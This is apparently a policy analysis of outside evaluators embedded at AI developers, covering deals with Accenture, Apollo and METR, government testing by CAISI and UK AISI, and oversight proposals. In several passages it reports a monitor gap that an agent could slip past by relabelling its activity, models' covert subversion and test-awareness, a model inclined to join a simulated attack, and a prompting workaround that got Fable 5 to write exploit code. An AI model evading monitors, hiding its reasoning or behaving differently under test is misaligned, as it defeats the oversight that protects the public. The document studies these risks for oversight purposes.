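Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day of the Forum's letter. Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the aims Anthropic intends. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff.

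Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, more than three times the annual federal funding for OSHA's consultation programme.

On paper, the access matches Amodei's pledge. But Anthropic admitted that it was still working out many details and there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators had started work by November. It also proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation on frontier AI, alongside risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. METR's 11-week study is still the best evidence of how Anthropic treats outsiders in practice. METR saw a great deal during the study but could publish much less of it.

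Accenture's independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to help firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them, according to Anthropic (2025). Accenture therefore makes money by getting businesses to use the models it evaluates. If its evaluators found that Claude was dangerous, its consultants would find it harder to sell Claude projects. This relationship fails the Forum's condition on other significant business.

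Accenture will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, but working for a rival wouldn't remove its conflict of interest. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar commercial deal with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

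Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Forum's signatories object only to payments that depend on the findings. A fixed fee avoids that objection, but a client can still reward a lenient evaluator by renewing its contract.

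Still, Accenture can probably recruit and train evaluators faster than a small nonprofit can, and it has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned the independence of METR, the obvious alternative, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In September, Anthropic promised to name more evaluators and was in talks with METR about joining the programme at METR's own expense. If Accenture works alongside evaluators who don't sell Claude projects, they may catch problems that it plays down.

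### OpenAI chooses four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long passages from OpenAI's announcement and from Apollo Research's account of its own terms.

Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, that comes to about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions:

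- training did not encourage subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim matters most, because the evidence for the other three depends on it. If a model could subvert OpenAI's safeguards without leaving visible reasoning, clean test results and records would be weak evidence for the others.

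The claim about internal use is also hard to establish because even a large sample can't rule out rare subversion. If Apollo checked 30,000 randomly chosen records of agents at work and found no subversion, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 10,000. At a million tasks a week, that would still allow up to 100 attempts weekly. Access doesn't solve this problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings.

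METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will receive saved copies of the model from different stages of training, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test the company's monitoring again.

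Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after their main training, according to ITPro. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs.

Goodfire is closer to an adviser than an independent evaluator. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the company might hope for another offer.

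| | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safeguards and company practices | Models and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Duration | Investment planned over five years | Four months for Apollo, in a "first phase" |
| Staff | A team led by Faculty | Six people from Apollo, plus staff of the other three |
| Access to systems | Comparable to an employee's | Chosen for each task, with no internal Slack |
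| Access to employees | Direct | Pre-approved contacts, and others on request |
| Payment | Anthropic pays Accenture | METR takes none; unclear for the others |
| Other business ties | Accenture helps clients adopt Claude | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Publication | Intended, but rules unsettled in September | Two reports from Apollo, some findings from Goodfire |
| Redaction | Unsettled in September | Apollo must consider requests to remove confidential information |
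| Escalation | Unsettled in September | No reported route to the board or a government |

OpenAI does well on the Forum's condition about using several organisations, because its four assessors have different skills and will study different problems. Anthropic had named only one evaluator by the end of September, though it had promised more.

Apollo's right to publish is also fairly strong. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

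### How OpenAI's access compares with an employee's

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. It gives each assessor the access it thinks the task requires, which can include source code, training data and unreleased models, but an employee can usually look further when something seems wrong. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted employee-like access to code and infrastructure.

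Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A developer has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but the power to approve each person could also let OpenAI reject assessors because it dislikes their opinions. A nuclear plant cannot reject a resident inspector for that reason.

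The limits on conversation may matter more than those on data. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to speak to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

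Suppose 100 people work on a training run, five of them know that a manager ignored a warning, and OpenAI approves 20 people for interview. If OpenAI picked the 20 at random, the list would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. If managers pick them, the chance could be much lower, even if they act in good faith, because they may choose the people who explain the project best. The approved list also stops assessors from following a lead from one person to the next without telling the company, though a team of six couldn't interview everyone anyway.

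OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

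This rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and may speak more freely if a casual remark won't appear in a report. But it works badly when Apollo has no access to Slack. Apollo can check an engineer's claim that a monitor was off for a weekend by looking for the gap in the monitoring records. If the engineer says instead that a manager told the team to ignore the monitor's alarms, the proof is probably in a message that Apollo can't read, so publication depends on OpenAI confirming an allegation against itself. A refusal to attest would at least be public, but readers wouldn't learn what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

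Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, defended the programme as giving deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also pointed out that no standards existed for such programmes and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a pilot, since assessors with a narrow task may finish it, whereas assessors with access to the whole company might be overwhelmed by material, as the three researchers nearly were in August. But OpenAI also wants the assessors to find failures it hasn't anticipated. If it decides beforehand which data and people are relevant, it will tend to leave out the places where it doesn't expect a problem.

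### Three dismissals

Assessors also depend on employees willing to help them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

The three claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thought the real reason was his repeated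 warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI declined to discuss the matter further. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with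 an outside safety organisation, though OpenAI maintained that there was more to it.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. The two accounts may also overlap. Someone whose job is to explain a company's systems to investigators must decide every day how much to disclose, and could believe it was part of the job to disclose something that the company considered a leak.

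Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with four assessors, including METR. Even after the announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly, Boise State Public Radio reports.

Whichever account is right, the remaining employees have reason to be careful. They know that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR, but they don't know exactly what he is supposed to have done, so they can't tell which conversations are safe. A list of approved contacts may help the people on it, who have explicit permission to talk, but the risk is greater for everyone else. The Forum's signatories asked developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but their five conditions don't protect the employees who speak to them. A written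 rule on what staff may tell an assessor, with an appeal to someone outside management, would provide much of that protection.

### Why the companies agreed

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. He presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify that companies were slowing down.

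Because developers need to verify each other's promises, each has a self-interested reason to support evaluators at every company, including its own. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $2 billion if its rival carries on, but only $500 million if the rival delays too. A developer that values the extra safety work at $1 billion will delay only if it believes its rival is also delaying. Evaluators inside both companies could make each one's promise to delay believable to the other. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that voluntary standards would work better with permanent embedded evaluators. Four-month assessments of selected topics would be a poor way to verify a delay, since a company could speed up as soon as the assessors left, or in a part of the business they couldn't see.

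OpenAI's stated reasons are more modest. It says it wants to find failures it has missed and give the public a clearer view of how it manages risk. It also wrote that the assessments "support" its commitments under the Accord. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. Altman made his pledge 17 days before the Accord, so the Accord can't explain the pledge, but it may explain why OpenAI delivered less than he had promised. The company's November programme easily meets the Accord's loose clause on outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge.

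Competition between the two companies is a more convincing explanation for the pledge itself. Altman responded to Amodei within a day and offered the same kind of access. In his November essay, Amodei describes trying to create this sort of pressure. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so he may have been ready to act before Amodei wrote.

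The California lawsuit probably did not cause OpenAI's programme. ITPro dates the suit to the week of the November announcement, more than a month after OpenAI said it was finalising the contracts. OpenAI could have expected to be sued, since California's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control. But a company that expects lawsuits has reasons both for and against inviting an assessor, because the invitation is evidence of care but the assessor's findings could become evidence of negligence.

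Commentators have also suggested that Anthropic had commercial motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. An agreed slowdown harms the leader less than it harms a company trying to catch up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that Amodei's essay was marketing for the share sale, but takes him at his word.

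These motives are plausible and compatible with sincere concern, but nobody has shown that they drove the decision. A company that only wanted good publicity would get most of it from the announcement and then have little reason to give evaluators the freedom to embarrass it. The terms on publication and escalation that Anthropic had not settled in September are therefore better evidence of its intentions than anything in Amodei's essays.

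### The other developers

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both publicly supported Amodei's proposal. Musk said only "Dario is right" and did not commit his company to any particular policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, The Straits Times reports. His worry is reasonable because the same few evaluators, especially METR, keep appearing at different companies.

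Google, Meta and SpaceXAI went a little further by signing the Accord, which commits them to some kind of outside evaluation but not to placing anyone inside the company. NPR's list of signatories did not include Microsoft. It is unclear whether any of the four has done more, and a developer could admit an evaluator without announcing it.

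## Government testers and voluntary commitments at AI companies

The American and British governments also test AI models, but only when the developer agrees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, does this in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Neither can block a release or order a company to change its safeguards. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so companies that deal with CAISI may also be considering what the rest of the government could do.

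### How the tests work

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By October, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

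The agreements let CAISI test models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with weakened or no safeguards, because a model's refusal to write a computer virus shows little about whether it could write one, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal.

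CAISI focuses on threats to national security. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, where other agencies give feedback on the tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Some of these experts know things a company can't easily find out, such as which details of a weapon are secret because they matter most. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

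CAISI also helps write new tests. With Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models, which got roughly half right. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A developer could learn from this that its safeguards have a gap, but would still have to work out how to close it.

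Government testers can do much of this without entering a developer's office, and NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention staff working at the companies. Anthropic came closer to offering a placement in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where it promised that its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators during pre-release tests, but it didn't specify where or for how long. Under a presidential order signed on 2 June 2026, the government could have up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer shares it with other partners, so a placement tied to such a test would probably last weeks. Without a placement, CAISI, like other outside testers, can't tell from a copy of a model how well the company monitors its own agents.

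### Money and influence

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the budget as $10 million, apparently without the loan. UK AISI's funding is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to ABC News. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. Even the $15 million figure is about a quarter of what the federal government spends on OSHA's safety consultations.

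CAISI has some highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on alignment at OpenAI, but it has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics worry that it could lead to findings being softened to please the technology industry. If so, the pressure would come from above, as Carmen Segarra alleged it did at the New York Fed.

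UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer, it has more influence inside its own government. It contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

### Whether developers changed their safeguards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

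This is some evidence that UK AISI is better at finding weaknesses, which would not be surprising given its larger staff. But the developers write the cards, and they may have to leave out anything CAISI found in classified tests. Transformer also counted discoveries, not repairs. A developer can credit a tester with finding a vulnerability and then choose not to fix it, so the cards Transformer describes don't show how often developers act on testers' findings.

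Anthropic has described one change to a safeguard in detail. On 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

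| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model |
| 26 June | The department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted its controls on Fable 5 |
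| 1 July | Customers regained access to Fable 5 |

The licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It then worked with the government and Amazon on a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The new classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

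CAISI seems to have played only a small part in this. Amazon found the weakness, and the Commerce Department's letter made fixing it urgent. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the public knows of this verdict only from Anthropic, the company being tested.

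It is also unclear whether Fable 5 needed the new classifier. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Amazon would not discuss the details. If Anthropic is right, the classifier made its product worse and did very little to improve safety.

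### The 2023 White House commitments

AI companies have also made broader safety promises that no agency enforces. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple signed up a year later. The commitments included letting outsiders attack the companies' models to find flaws, sharing information about risks, and protecting the models from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each company, two researchers separately looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer in about 76% of cases and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Companies scored 53% on average, with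 OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest.

| When the company signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

The first two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months to publish something, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The score of Inflection, a smaller company that signed in July 2023, supports this view. It was only 36.7%, below the average for the September group. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%. All six are large AI developers and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes safety advice. The type of company seems to matter more than when it signed, which is again a selection effect.

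Companies did worst at showing that they protected their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but that doesn't fit the scores for individual companies.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three.

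These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a good deal from what they did. A company that keeps its excellent security secret gets the same zero as one with no security, and companies have good reasons not to tell thieves how their defences work. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. Some of the zeros also went to companies that hardly develop models themselves and so have few weights to protect, while many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because they didn't make any.

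The study also has no scores from before 2023, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company might have earned all its points by describing what it was already doing.

By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Google and Microsoft would presumably earn it now for the agreements they signed in May 2026, bringing the total to four of the 16 companies. xAI isn't counted because it never signed the 2023 commitments. Also in May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer, leaving less public evidence of cooperation even as more companies agreed to it.

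Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the White House Accord of September 2026. The accord may therefore have the same weakness as the 2023 commitments.

### Why companies cooperate with testers who can't stop them

Developers get some of the benefits of testing. CAISI's experts may find a problem that would have embarrassed the company after release, which is a private benefit (B) in the model from the first section. The company risks little, because CAISI can't delay the release and no longer publishes what it finds. A company may also hope to influence future rules or make its rivals follow them. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give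 CAISI more money and support.

Fear of stronger government action is another possible reason. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, seems to be evidence against it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

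The Next Web reports that an earlier, tougher draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May. TechTarget points out that the final version may not be entirely voluntary in practice, because some AI companies want federal contracts.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter. The order's clause on licensing limited only the order itself, and the department relied on export law instead. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as unprecedented. The department had advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees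 in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The directive may well have been unlawful, but the threat is still real. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that customers lost access to the model for 18 days, and a court case can easily take longer than that. A developer with a new model to sell therefore has a strong reason to settle with the government before arguing about the law.

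This threat can't explain the agreements of August 2024, because nobody then had reason to expect such a directive. Anthropic and OpenAI may have feared regulation in general, since the Biden administration had already imposed some requirements on AI developers by executive order. The agreements of May 2026 are harder to judge. Anthropic says it had been working with the government on the approach behind the June order since about late April, so Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have known that compulsory review was possible when they signed.

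The threat explains what happened after 12 June much better. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer that agreed to such a request on 26 June and called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability". Anthropic promised the government earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power on the day it announced the end of the controls. These promises went further than its cooperation over the previous nearly two years.

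Still, a company that wants to avoid a shutdown may gain little by cooperating with CAISI. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $300 million, and full cooperation costs $3 million in staff time and delay. Cooperation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than one percentage point. That will happen only if the people who order shutdowns care about the test results. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that the agency's work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

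At nuclear plants, by contrast, the resident inspector who finds a violation works for the agency that can punish it. An AI developer has good reason to keep the White House happy, but it could try to do so by calling the right adviser instead of fixing the problems CAISI found.

The voluntary framework could connect the tests more closely to the government's decisions. The director of the NSA will decide which models it covers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and officials finished the framework in August. But the White House planned to share the criteria only with the developers and researchers who need them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. As of 10 September, the White House had not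 published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether doing well in the tests gives a developer any protection from another directive.

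## Proposals to station government or independent specialists at AI developers

CAISI tests the models that developers choose to hand over. Several proposals would give outsiders much fuller access to the developers themselves. The proposals differ mainly in whether the specialists would work for a government supervisor, an independent evaluation organisation or a private auditing firm.

### Government supervisors

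Peter Wills, whose 2025 paper Charnock and colleagues cite, wants governments to supervise frontier AI developers much as they supervise large banks. Supervisors would have a legal right to almost any information they requested, including internal documents, records of what the models did, and interviews with staff. They would also have broad discretion over how to respond, and Wills suggests letting them block, delay or reverse a model's release, or order the developer to change the model. That power matters most when a safety measure would cost the developer more than it saves, because supervisors are then unlikely to persuade the developer to adopt it.

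A supervisor of this kind doesn't necessarily need to be based at the company. Inspectors have to visit a nuclear plant to see a leaking pipe, but most of what an AI developer does is recorded on computers. British bank regulators generally work from their own offices, and an AI supervisor could likewise read a developer's monitoring alerts every day from a government building. The supervisor would need to visit mainly for work too sensitive to do elsewhere, such as studying the internals of an unreleased model.

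On this view, supervisors need continuous access more than they need to be based at the developer's offices. A developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and can change what its AI agents are permitted to do at any time, so an annual inspection or a pre-release review could come too late.

This argument is convincing for records but less so for people. Charnock and colleagues expect that on-site evaluators may hear concerns that employees haven't raised with management. But employees might also censor themselves around an outsider or take sensitive conversations elsewhere. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The plan to move American examiners out of the banks might have provided some evidence, but it stalled.

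Close supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team that size can get to know one company's systems and managers well, but this closeness also makes regulatory capture more likely. Governments could afford similar teams for AI because there are so few frontier developers. However, a new AI supervisor might wait too long to act, as supervisors did before Silicon Valley Bank failed, even though they had extensive access and strong legal powers.

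### Independent evaluators who publish their findings

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, would give the job to independent evaluators. They set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators must make.

| Choice | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of the developer's agents, the agents' permissions and security, and whether models pursue the intended aims | All three, at a minimum |
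| How to gather information | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as senior staff who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, until the work is finished, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after a major event, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What to agree beforehand | Access, security, independence and legal protection | All four |
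| What to publish | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where to take unresolved concerns | Nowhere in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or the government | The employee and then the board, with the government added as the practice matures |

Under these terms, evaluators would get whatever they requested unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI's current contracts instead let the company decide what each task requires.

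One of METR's findings at Anthropic shows why this access matters. Anthropic's monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could avoid them entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this. Unlike a three-week visitor, an evaluator who stays can also check that the fix still works after the next redesign.

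Evaluators who stay can also study a model while the developer is training it. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model can stop showing a bad tendency without losing it, so a test of the finished model may miss it. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment.

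The reporting rules would help show whether developers do what specialists recommend. Evaluators would list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish which ones it intended to adopt and how, explain why it rejected any important ones, and report its progress. Outsiders could then estimate an adoption rate, which they couldn't do from METR's first visits. They could also see whether evaluators were asking only for easy changes.

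The escalation path is less satisfactory because it could be slow. If the senior employee and the board each took two weeks to consider a warning, a government body would hear about it only after four weeks, during which agents that carry out a million tasks a week would complete four million. A fixed deadline at each level would help, as would a direct route to the government for imminent dangers. Without a law, the developer would have to agree to these arrangements and could refuse any it disliked.

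### Evaluators whom the government sends in

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes combining these two models in his 2026 essay *Send them in*. Independent organisations would employ the evaluators, and the US government would secure their access to developers. A few evaluators would always be stationed at each developer, where they would read logs and internal messages, question executives, and communicate directly with government agencies. They would also investigate incidents when officials asked them to.

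Leicht gives several reasons not to use government staff. The government has too few experts, and its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy. If the government builds up a team in the Commerce Department but the Treasury then takes over AI policy, the team's expertise may be wasted. This worry is plausible, because CAISI has changed directors rapidly. Leicht also thinks safety researchers would stop talking if someone from the NSA joined their chat channel, but they already know and trust the evaluators. He considers it too intrusive to put officials inside private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does.

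Representative Josh Gottheimer disagrees. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government could give evaluators clearances, but it can't quickly create more evaluators. Leicht himself thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job and that Apollo can't quite do it yet.

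Leicht accepts that familiarity also makes evaluators easier to capture. He expects the danger to shrink once the government requires their presence, because they will no longer depend on an invitation from the developer. That seems right, but they would then depend on the administration, which stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments and could also stop sending in an evaluator whose findings were inconvenient. A law that guaranteed the evaluators' funding and right to publish would reduce this risk.

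Leicht would prefer a law, but he doubts that Congress will pass one in time. In the meantime, he proposes that White House officials phone a developer and ask it to let the evaluators in. He calls this objectionable, but he expects developers to comply, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic won't want to endanger their share sales. Anthropic's promises to the government after the export controls in June support this prediction. The government could later formalise the arrangement with contracts, or turn some evaluators into federally funded research centres.

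The evaluators would still be advisers, and officials would have to decide separately whether to act on each report. This makes the plan easy to start but leaves its effect on developers uncertain.

### Private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues would rely on a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. They would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors might spend time inside the company but wouldn't have to stay. Periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as how managers make decisions, and automated monitoring would cover the rest. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed.

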